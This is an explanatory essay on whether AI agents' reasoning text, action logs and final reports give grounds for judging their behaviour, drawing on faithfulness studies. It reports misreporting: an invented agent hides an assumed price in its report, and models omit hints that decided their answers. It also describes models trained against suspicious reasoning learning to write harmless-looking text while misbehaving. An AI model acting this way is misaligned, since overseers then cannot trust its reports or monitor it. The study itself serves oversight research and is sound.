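# Reasoning text and action logs of AI agents as grounds for judging their behaviour

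## What an agent's record contains and what would make it grounds for judgement

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses again. Agents write and test code, search the web, fill in forms and compile reports, sometimes over dozens of steps and with nobody watching. The record of this work usually includes text in which the model appears to reason about the task, a log of its actions and their results, and a closing message to the user. Someone deciding whether to accept the work, or trying to find out what went wrong with it, often has little other evidence.

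How good an agent's record is as evidence depends on which part the reader looks at, who wrote that part, and what the reader wants to find out.

### The agent loop

Documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a typical run. A user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The model requests a run of the test suite, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests two files and receives their contents. It edits one and has the tests run again, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a message with no tool request ("Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now"), which ends the run.

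An agent's loop ends when the model stops calling tools, unless it first reaches a developer's cap on turns or spending. When the model ends the loop, nothing outside it has established that the job is complete. Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering* is fairly careful on this point. It says the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back something "it believes works".

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a sequence

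τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a the action it takes and o what it observes in return. Success or failure belongs to the whole sequence, so a slip early on can spoil the result even if every later step is in order. The notation also makes it easy to see where the trouble will be. Software can copy the actions and observations to a file as they happen. It can't do that for whatever computation inside the model settled the next action, and the nearest thing a reader gets is what the model writes about it. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, list this opacity among the main risks of deploying agents: the way an agent breaks down goals and reaches decisions remains "largely unobservable".

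### The parts of a record and who writes them

This invented example is modelled on a task given to people trying out a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). A family of two adults, a five-year-old and a toddler plans to visit an aquarium four times in a year, and asks an agent how much annual passes would save over day tickets. A day ticket costs $40 per adult, the toddler gets in free, and the passes cost $300 in all. The agent can't find the youth price, so it assumes $30 and reports a saving of $140. The youth price is actually $25, so the correct saving is (2 × 40 + 25) × 4 − 300 = $120.

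| Line | Part of the record | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated plan | Model | Find day-ticket and pass prices, then compare the cost of four visits. |
| 2 | Tool call | Model | Open the aquarium's ticket page. |
| 3 | Tool result | Environment | Adults $40. Under 3 free. Annual passes for the family $300. |
| 4 | Tool call | Model | Search the site for "youth ticket price". |
| 5 | Tool result | Environment | No matching pages. |
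| 6 | Reasoning text | Model | No youth price found. Assume $30. 2 × 40 + 30 = 110 a visit, 440 for four visits, minus 300 = 140. |
| 7 | Final report | Model | Annual passes will save your family $140 over four visits. |

The model wrote five of the seven lines. They are not all alike, though.

*Reasoning text* is text that the model generates before an answer or an action; many papers call it a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. The same process generates the reasoning and the answer. *What is reasoning*, an essay for software developers, illustrates this with OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The model emits a marker that opens an analysis channel, writes its reasoning, then emits another marker that opens the channel for the final answer. A small program routes the two stretches of text to different places.

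The *stated plan* also comes from the model, although in some products the user contributes to it. Magentic-UI, the interface in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, lets people edit the plan before the agent starts. A plan at the top of a record shows what the agent set out to do, but not whether it kept to the plan.

In a *tool call*, the model's words are the act, or at least the attempt. The request to open the ticket page causes the page to open, so the agent cannot have said one thing and done another. But the attempt can fail. For example, if a permission rule blocks the call, Anthropic's software returns a rejection message instead of a result. A reader therefore needs both the call and the result to establish that something happened.

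A *tool result* comes from the environment, meaning the website, file system or test program that the agent was using. These are the only lines in the example that the model did not compose, which is why so much rests on them later. Two qualifications apply even so. The model chose where to look, and the ticket page and the site search may have been poor places to look for a youth price. And some results have a model behind them after all. Agents can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own working memory, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to its coding agent, explains that the main agent gets back only a summary when the subagent finishes. That summary sits where a reader would expect a tool's output, but it is one model's account of its own work. (The raw format invites a sillier confusion. Anthropic's interface files tool results under "user" messages,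 so in an unprocessed log most of the lines bearing the user's label are nothing the user ever typed.)

The *final report* is the model's closing message about what it did and found. The model writes it from what is left in its working memory, which after a long run may not be the original log. When the memory fills up, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. If an agent assumed a price at step 10 and writes its report at step 200, it may be relying on a summary that leaves out the assumption.

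### What users of the main products see

The table above shows the reasoning text in full. For the leading commercial models, almost nobody outside the company gets to see that.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the reference page for developers who build on its models, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning text. A developer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but the current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default. A request for the model to spell out its internal reasoning in its answer may be refused. A developer can instead show "progress updates", short notes between tool calls on what the model has just found and what it will do next. Anthropic describes these as written for the person watching the agent, rather than as reasoning. The developer receives only a summary of each note. The model can skip updates, and it writes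 fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, where a watcher would presumably want them most. Under the setting that returns summaries of everything, progress updates and summarised reasoning look the same.

OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and returns a summary only on request. Its interface labels intermediate messages "commentary" and has a separate label for the "final answer". Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement for the Gemini 3 series, with "thought summaries" that the developer has to switch on.

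These are rules for developers, who decide how much to pass on to their applications' users, and the finished products vary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a mode in which several agents work in parallel and the user can open each completed task to see what that agent did. On OpenAI's developer forum, a participant in the thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* complains that Codex, the company's coding agent, shows only headings where the developer interface offers detailed summaries. Magentic-UI shows about as much as any product does: the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots of the browser.

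Users of Anthropic's models receive the full reasoning, but only in encrypted form, so that software can pass it back to the model on the next turn. The blogger McCanna looked for the reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code saves to disk and found a 600-character signature with no text beside it. McCanna advised readers to know this before promising anyone an audit trail.

Unlike closed models, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give access to their raw reasoning text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells people who host those models to return the raw text unless a request excludes it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used DeepSeek R1 for the experiments in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* because it gives access to this text.

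If the product the aquarium family uses hides the reasoning text, they can't see the line with the assumed $30, and the only remaining clue is that no tool result contains a youth price. If the product shows a summary, they will see the assumption only if the summarising model included it. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a missing ticket price probably isn't a key idea in most runs.

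### Result, conduct and reasons

"Was the agent right?" can mean several things, and a record may settle one of them while leaving the others open.

The family may want to know whether the *result* is right. It isn't, by $20, though the passes are still worth buying.

Or they may care whether the agent's *conduct* was acceptable. The agent used a guess in place of a fact and didn't disclose the guess in its report, which would be just as objectionable if the youth price had turned out to be exactly $30 and the answer correct. Conversely, an agent that copies an outdated price from the aquarium's own website has behaved well, even though its answer is wrong.

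In the reasoning text, the agent says it made an assumption because it found no price. It doesn't say why it chose $30 over $25 or why it didn't tell the family about the assumption. An engineer who wants to stop this from happening again needs those answers more than the corrected total.

### Grounds as a likelihood ratio

Evidence supports a judgement to the extent that one would expect to see something else if the judgement were false. Statisticians express this with the likelihood ratio:

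LR = P(this record, if the behaviour was sound) ÷ P(this record, if it was not)

A record gives a user *grounds* for judging the behaviour sound when this ratio is above 1 and the user can make use of the features of the record that make it so. If the ratio is 1, the record is no help in judging the behaviour, however detailed or well written it is. A ratio below 1 counts against the agent. "Sound" here refers to the result, the conduct or the reasons, depending on which is being judged, and the same record can have a different ratio for each.

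Suppose that 100 runs of tasks like the aquarium one give 50 right results and 50 wrong ones (all the numbers here are made up). If a confident one-sentence report ends 48 of the right runs and 40 of the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.96 ÷ 0.80 = 1.2. Of the 88 runs that end with such a report, 55% are right, so a reader who started at 50% has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that every price in the calculation also appears in a tool result in 45 of the right runs but only 5 of the wrong ones. That ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and a reader who finds all the prices there can be 90% confident that the result is right. In general, the reader's new odds that the behaviour was sound are their earlier odds multiplied by the ratio.

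A record in which the model repeats itself at length may contain only one piece of evidence. The joint likelihood ratio for two pieces of evidence A and B is the ratio for A times the ratio for B *given A*. The figure of $140 appears in the reasoning text and again in the final report. A model that has just calculated $140 will almost certainly report $140, whether it read the youth price on a website or made it up, so the second ratio is close to 1 and the repetition adds almost no evidence.

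Evidence gives a user grounds for judgement only if the user can make use of it. The encrypted reasoning on a Claude Code user's disk might distinguish sound runs from unsound ones very well, but it gives that user no grounds for judging any run because they can't read it.

### The case for relying on the record

People do rely on these records, and the case for doing so is not a silly one. It needs four premises:

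1. The reasoning text states what moved the agent.
2. The reasoning text helped to produce the action.
3. The action log and the final report are true to what the agent did.
4. Readers can use all this to tell sound behaviour from unsound.

If all four hold, sound and unsound runs leave different records, and a reader can tell which kind is on the screen.

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it states what actually led the agent to act. Readers naturally assume that it does, because the text comes before the action, is in plain language and usually fits what the agent then does. Google advises developers who get a disappointing response to study the thought summaries to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion", which is good advice only if the summaries reflect the reasons that actually produced the response. Palod and colleagues observe that people often take reasoning text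 as an account of where an answer came from, and argue that they have no warrant to. Where a product shows a summary, the summary must be faithful to the reasoning text, and the reasoning text must be faithful to whatever led the agent to act.

On whether the text helps produce the action, Anthropic tells developers that Claude draws on its thinking to produce the final answer, and that this is why thinking improves performance on mathematics, coding and long agentic tasks. If so, changing the text should change what comes after it. If the assumed $30 were changed to $20 before the agent continued, the agent should tell the family about a saving of $100. Either this premise or the one about reasons can be true without the other. The text may contribute to the calculation but omit the consideration that decided the outcome, or it may name the right consideration but have no effect because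 the decision was already settled.

The log seems more likely than the report to be true to what happened, because software keeps the log while the model writes the report. Claude Code, for example, saves each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine as the work proceeds. A reported claim such as "All three tests pass now" is easy to compare with the test output. The aquarium report is harder to check this way because it presents a total based on a guess as though it were based on prices, without misdescribing any action. Chaduvula and colleagues regard reasoning text as self-reported and liable to diverge from the real causes of behaviour. They want systems to link each stated intention to the matching action and result, and to flag any mismatch.

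The premise about readers depends on what people do, so it can fail even if the agent satisfies everything else. Someone in the family has to open the record, read as far as the $30 line, recognise the figure as a guess and see that it changes the answer. That is easy in a seven-line record, but a real run may involve dozens of tool calls, and the reader delegated the task to spend less time on it.

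A user needs more of the premises for some judgements than for others. The family can check the $140 without considering the agent's reasons, provided that the log is accurate and somebody reads it. The log also contains most of what they would want to know about the agent's conduct. Only the engineer asking why the agent guessed, and why it kept quiet, has to rely on the reasoning text as a true and effective statement of reasons.

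## What makes reasoning text a genuine rationale

Suppose the aquarium agent had written "attractions usually charge children about three-quarters of the adult price" just before it assumed a youth price of $30. That would be a decent reason to assume $30, but it might have had nothing to do with the choice. Perhaps the model chose $30 because it is a common ticket price in the text it learned from, and produced the remark to fit that price.

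The same problem arises with people. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that someone can have a reason for an act, and do the act, without acting *for* that reason, because the reason must also have caused the act. For example, a manager might sack an employee for being late every morning. The lateness would justify the sacking, and the manager knows about it, but the manager may have acted out of a grudge and hardly cared about the lateness.

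So the premise that reasoning text states what moved the agent is a claim about causes. Reading the text can occasionally refute this claim, for instance when the steps don't lead to the answer, but can't establish it. Language model researchers similarly distinguish faithful explanations from those that are merely *plausible*, meaning that readers find them convincing. The remark about three-quarters is plausible, but its wording doesn't show whether it is faithful.

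### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness down into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. In their main example, a user asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

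*Causal relevance* requires each step to make a difference to the answer. One test is to replace a step with its negation and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the model had also remarked, correctly, that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. The other steps still produce the 30, with no errors and nothing hidden. But the model would presumably still answer 30 if the remark were negated, so the remark fails the test.

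*Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to rest on the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues add a false hint to the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy that line into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the figure came from. This breaks several conditions at once, since the sum is wrong and the text omits its source. The nearest thing to a failure of dependence alone is a variant with a *correct* hint, in which the model copies 30 from the prompt and then remarks that the prompt's figure agrees with its own. Now the arithmetic is right and the text names everything that played a part, but it presents the hint as a check on the derivation when the hint supplied the answer. (Even here the earlier steps are probably idle, so relevance suffers too. None of the failures that Barez and colleagues collect from the literature breaks dependence by itself.)

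*Completeness* requires the text to include every important cause, though not every internal operation. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, adds 36 and 59. They found something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", working alongside a more ordinary calculation. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues treat this as a failure of completeness in which the other conditions may still be met, because the carrying steps are valid and can have some effect on the answer, but leave out other important causes. That reading fits best if the model writes the steps before it answers. In the experiment, the model gave its description after the answer, so the description could not have affected it.

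*Soundness* requires the reasoning to be correct. Suppose the model takes the hypotenuse to be 5 + 12 = 17 and answers 34. If it really did get 34 that way, its text meets the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues are not quite consistent about this case. They grant that soundness isn't a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately, but then call the four conditions jointly necessary. It seems better not to require soundness for a genuine rationale, since a text that shows exactly where the model went wrong is useful to an engineer looking for a bug.

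A reader can sometimes spot unfaithful text without an experiment, though most failures leave no visible sign in the text. A model may miscalculate the hypotenuse as 16, then write that it is adding "the hypotenuse length of 13", and arrive at 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so something other than those steps produced the answer.

### Factors that the text leaves out

To detect reasoning text that isn't a genuine rationale, researchers usually put a hint in the prompt. They then select the cases where the hint changes the model's answer and count how often the reasoning text mentions it.

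In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing example multiple-choice questions, with the options ordered so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions even when it was wrong, which cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering. The explanations instead gave detailed arguments for whichever answer the model had picked.

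Models trained to reason at length acknowledged what had influenced their answers more often, but still not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt. When the suggestion swayed the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans, using their own hints, found rates of 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which did not have that training. R1's two rates differ by twenty points, which is a reason not to treat any of these figures as a fixed property of a model.

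In one case, Lindsey and colleagues observed the rationalisation inside the model. They gave it a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. Internally, it had started from 4 and worked backwards to find that the cosine had to be 0.8.

Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also depended on the kind of hint, with models acknowledging appeals to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

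These acknowledgement rates determine what a reader can infer when a text mentions no outside influence. If we generously assume that a model never reports an influence that wasn't there, its text will never mention a hint when no hint decided the answer. A model with a 25% acknowledgement rate will also fail to mention the hint in 75% of the runs where one did decide the answer. The likelihood ratio in favour of "no hint decided this" is then 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3, which is very weak evidence. At a rate of 89.9%, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.101, or about 10, which is substantial evidence. Few users will know their model's rate.

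A model that is candid in its reasoning text may still not be candid in its reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 of the cases where these models gave the hinted answer, and finds that they diverge in 55.4%. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the best at acknowledging hints, the figure is 92.5%. The model may be mentioning the hint in its reasoning and leaving it out of the reply. If so, its better score doesn't help someone who sees only the reply.

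The most relevant experiment for agents is probably in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026). Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. The researchers wrote scenarios on which people disagree, such as a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added signs of which side the user favoured. These signs were either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and the same wording appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. Among answers that took the user's side, the researchers counted how often the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

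All 15 open-weight models recorded it less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user message and tool by at most 7 points.

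In some cases, the model may not have mentioned the cue because it didn't affect the answer. Each scenario came with cues in both directions, so a model that ignored the cue and picked a side would match the user about half the time. The models matched the user 43% to 58% of the time. Gema and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the model took no firm position without a cue, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If cues from tools influence models less, part of the gap reflects that difference rather than worse reporting.

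A good deal of published research depends on reasoning text being faithful. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, up to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and had "chain-of-thought" or a similar term in the abstract. They used GPT-4o to identify, from excerpts of each paper, which claims would be false if reasoning text did not reflect a model's computation. In 217 papers, or 21.7%, a method or a safety argument would have failed. The share was 14 of 35 in medical AI and 14 of 37 in autonomous systems.

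The overall figure is probably too high. A human annotator classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and disagreed about ten that GPT-4o had put in this group. GPT-4o would flag about 22 papers in a typical hundred. Subtracting ten leaves about 12, or roughly one in eight, plus any that GPT-4o missed.

### Whether an omission makes the text unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) think researchers have overinterpreted hint experiments. A model's computation runs through many parts at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. A text that omits the hint may be incomplete but accurate about what it includes.

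They first reproduced the standard result. In three small models, at least 80% of the texts left out the hint that had changed the answer. Many of the same texts, more than half in some models, counted as faithful under other tests, which corrupt the text or make the model unlearn particular steps.

They then reasoned that if a hint drops out for lack of room, it should turn up when the model tries again. They drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one text in *k* attempts would mention the hint:

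faithful@k = average over questions of [ 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of samples that gave the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured some answer, gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata, or consisted of black squares beside an option, extra samples hardly helped.

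This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a user gets one text, not sixteen. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its samples will mention it at least once in sixteen tries about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Zaman and Srivastava reply that if models were only occasionally faithful, the curve would rise for every kind of hint, and it doesn't. That is a fair point about what causes the omissions, but the flat curves are the worst case for readers, who would still miss the metadata however many texts they read.

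Their most interesting result concerns how the hint does its work. They measured the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, and split the effect of the hint in two:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original text) − p(plain question, original text)

indirect effect = p(plain question, text written under the hint) − p(plain question, original text)

The indirect effect is the hint's effect on a model that sees the reasoning the hint produced but not the hint itself. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly non-zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

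So these texts were not mere decoration, which supports the premise that reasoning text helps to produce what follows. For the premise about reasons, it is bad news. The professor's opinion has shaped an argument that looks as if it stands on its own, and the reader has no way to discount for it. Nor does the appeal to incompleteness quite meet the charge. Barez and colleagues don't ask a text to report everything, only the important causes, and a hint that flipped the answer is surely one of those. What survives is a narrower point, and a correct one: an omission doesn't show that the rest of the text is false. (The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint was itself poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated the corruption and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.)

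### Whether the text means what it appears to mean

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that people shouldn't read the text before an answer as thinking at all. The training that produces reasoning models typically rewards correct answers and ignores what comes before them, so the earlier text need not mean what it would if a person had written it. DeepSeek's developers were impressed when R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person who says "aha" has had a change of mental state, while the only change for the model is one more word in its input.

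Their best evidence comes from small models trained on maze problems, each paired with the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, and the path it found. Since A\* is an exact procedure, a program can check whether the steps a model generates are valid. The validity of the steps was only loosely related to whether the model found the right path. They then trained more models on data that paired each solution with the steps for a different maze. These models did about as well, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed proper and swapped steps, perhaps because the models needed a consistent pattern and its meaning mattered little.

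The same group got a similar result with Llama and Qwen language models. Models they fine-tuned on wrong intermediate steps and right answers outperformed models fine-tuned on right steps. This extends the finding to models trained on much of the internet, where one could reasonably expect English sentences to affect the answer more than intermediate steps do in a maze solver.

These experiments show that a model can give good answers without meaningful working, so a good answer is weak evidence that the working before it is what it looks like. The working may still have meaning in some cases. Kambhampati and colleagues argue only that any readable meaning may be accidental and that users can't count on it. The hint experiments suggest that it isn't wholly accidental. If a model names the hint in nine out of ten cases where the hint decided the answer, it is reporting a real influence on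 its answers, unless it comments on every hint in its prompt whether or not the hint had any effect.

They make an exception for agents. A tool call commits the model to something in the outside world, and the tool that receives it has to be able to interpret it. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to the action log.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Some researchers have tried to assess explanations without settling what goes on inside the model. If an explanation gives the model's real criteria, reading it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

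Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way on 7,000 pairs of questions. A model reads, say, a short description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees all this together with another patient who differs in one or two respects, and has to guess what the first model will answer. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

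NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) for GPT-5.2 is (0.8205 − 0.7250) ÷ 0.2750, or about 35%. All 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Explanations that misled all five predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
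| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The last column counts explanations that led every predictor to the wrong guess. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

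This is the best evidence in favour of models' explanations, but it supports the premise about reasons less strongly than the headline result suggests. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations scored between 28% and 33%, and the models' own scored only 1.7 to 4.3 points higher. The difference is statistically solid and suggests that models have some special access to their own criteria. But around nine-tenths of the benefit was available from an unrelated model that was guessing at those criteria. The predictors therefore mostly gained a sensible account of why *a* model might give that answer, which is close to what Davidson would call a justification.

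Two further details matter for anyone reading an agent's record. In the Qwen 3 family, the short explanations written for users were more useful to the predictors than the raw reasoning text, which was over five times as long. And the questions were all yes-or-no classifications, mostly built from tables of data, which is a friendlier setting than an agent's work. (In a similar comparison, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people as well as models make the predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.)

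Training can make reasoning text a better predictor of a model's answers, at least where researchers know what to train for. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning text that let another model predict their answers to altered questions. When the altered question removed a planted hint, a monitor's score for detecting the hint's influence rose by 35 points. With more general alterations, prediction improved by only 2 points. The larger gain also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. Before this training, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones, so waiting for bigger models may not help.

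In ordinary use, a model's behaviour can have causes that nobody would think to plant in a prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in realistic conversations, then edits the prompt to find the cause. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misread a line of code that picks a random number and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. In reasoning models, the system found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the reasoning text.

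### People misreport their reasons too

One objection is that this holds models to a standard that people don't meet. In a study described in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's classic paper on people, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They tended to choose the pair on the far right and said they chose it for its quality. When the researchers asked whether position had played a part, almost all of them denied it. Turpin and colleagues got much the same result when they tested GPT-3.5 with the position of an answer.

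The shoppers weren't lying, so a false account of one's reasons doesn't prove deceit, in a person or in a model. People's explanations also remain useful even though some of them are wrong. But comparing models with people doesn't make poor evidence any better. If a shopper's account is poor evidence of why they chose the stockings, we should be careful with shoppers' accounts too.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard anyway. The strongest is that in serious matters nobody relies on a person's word alone: there are documents, licences and cross-examination, whereas people often take reasoning text as it stands. They also point out that training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its text. When developers have penalised models for suspicious reasoning, some models have learned to write harmless-looking text and misbehave regardless. (People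 learn to hide their motives too, of course, though rarely under such systematic pressure.)

Their remaining reason is that researchers are allowed to examine the inside of a model, but not of a person. That is true in principle, but when Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity, none made it better at telling which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour than it was with the transcript alone. All three tools had previously helped researchers find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into models.

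## Whether the reasoning text produces the action

A language model generates each word from the text before it, including its own. An experimenter can therefore test whether reasoning text helps to produce an agent's actions by editing that text before the model continues.

In the aquarium run, for example, the experimenter would change the assumed youth price from $30 to $20, let the agent continue from there, and see whether the reported saving changed too.

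### Changing one step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, writes this test in notation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. A question q leads to reasoning steps s₁ to sₙ and then to an answer a. The experimenter picks a step k, has a second model write a contrary step s'_k, and makes the replacement

do(s_k = s'_k)

The "do" means that the experimenter forces the step to take this value. Collecting runs in which the agent happened to assume $20 wouldn't be the same, since those runs may differ in other ways (perhaps the agent had seen a cheaper ticket somewhere). After the replacement, the agent writes all the later steps afresh and reaches a new answer a*. The score is

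φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

where S is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1. A φ near 0 means that the contrary step made almost no difference.

Khanzadeh ran the test on GPT-4o, always reversing the first step, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how similar the new answers were to the originals. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of mathematical ones. In one run, GPT-4o had to start from the premise that people are not changing the climate, but its final answer was almost identical to the original. The contrast with mathematics is believable, because a model can recall a fact without deriving it but has to work out a long sum.

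Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is theatre, but the test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The model writes the later steps afresh, so it can notice and correct the false step, and Khanzadeh reports that it often did. A model that writes "that can't be right" and corrects itself is arguably making good use of its reasoning text, but the score doesn't distinguish it from a model that ignores the text.

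The design has other weaknesses. Khanzadeh made no harmless edits for comparison, so nobody knows how often an answer would have changed anyway. The paper mentions both 500 questions and 30 audited runs, but the percentages can't all come from the 30 runs, because 96% requires at least 23 runs and 92% at least another 12, for a total of 35. GPT-4o was also answering questions throughout, with no tools to call or actions to choose.

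### Giving an acting agent a wrong reason

ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions of its surroundings and types commands such as "take cloth 1 from countertop 1". In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 400 situations from ALFWorld and asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to pick the better of two actions in each. An expert had chosen one action, and a language model had proposed the other.

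In some runs, the researchers let the model reason freely. In others, they closed its reasoning before it could write anything. In a third set, they inserted a plausible argument for the worse action, as though the model had written it, and left the model only the final choice. They repeated all this with a copy of the model that they had trained to make such choices by rewarding it for picking the expert's action, whatever it wrote beforehand.

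| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice, own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct choice, no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct choice, wrong argument inserted | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the wrong argument | 81.75% | 28.25% |

(The last two rows don't add up to 100% because some responses matched neither action.)

The original model followed the wrong argument 81.75% of the time, so text inserted in place of its reasoning can change its action. But its own reasoning did not improve its accuracy, which was slightly higher without it. These are totals, so the reasoning may have corrected some choices and made others wrong. Still, they give little reason to credit the reasoning when this model picks the right action.

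The trained model was much harder to mislead, following the wrong argument only 28.25% of the time. Its own reasoning also had some effect, since removing it lowered accuracy by 5.75 points. These results conflict with a score like Khanzadeh's, which treats resistance to a false step as a sign that the text has no influence. By that score, training made the text matter less, while the removal test suggests that it came to matter more. Users would want a model to check an argument against the state of the kitchen and reject it if the two conflict.

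How much reasoning text can change a choice also depends on how settled the choice already is. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid, wrote its reasoning and moved one cell. The researchers cut the reasoning off at various points, made the model choose a move immediately and recorded the probability it gave to each possible move.

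They then added one sentence stating that the model's second-favourite move was correct. When the move the model would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested move. When that probability was 0.95 or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Project Ariadne lacks this comparison.

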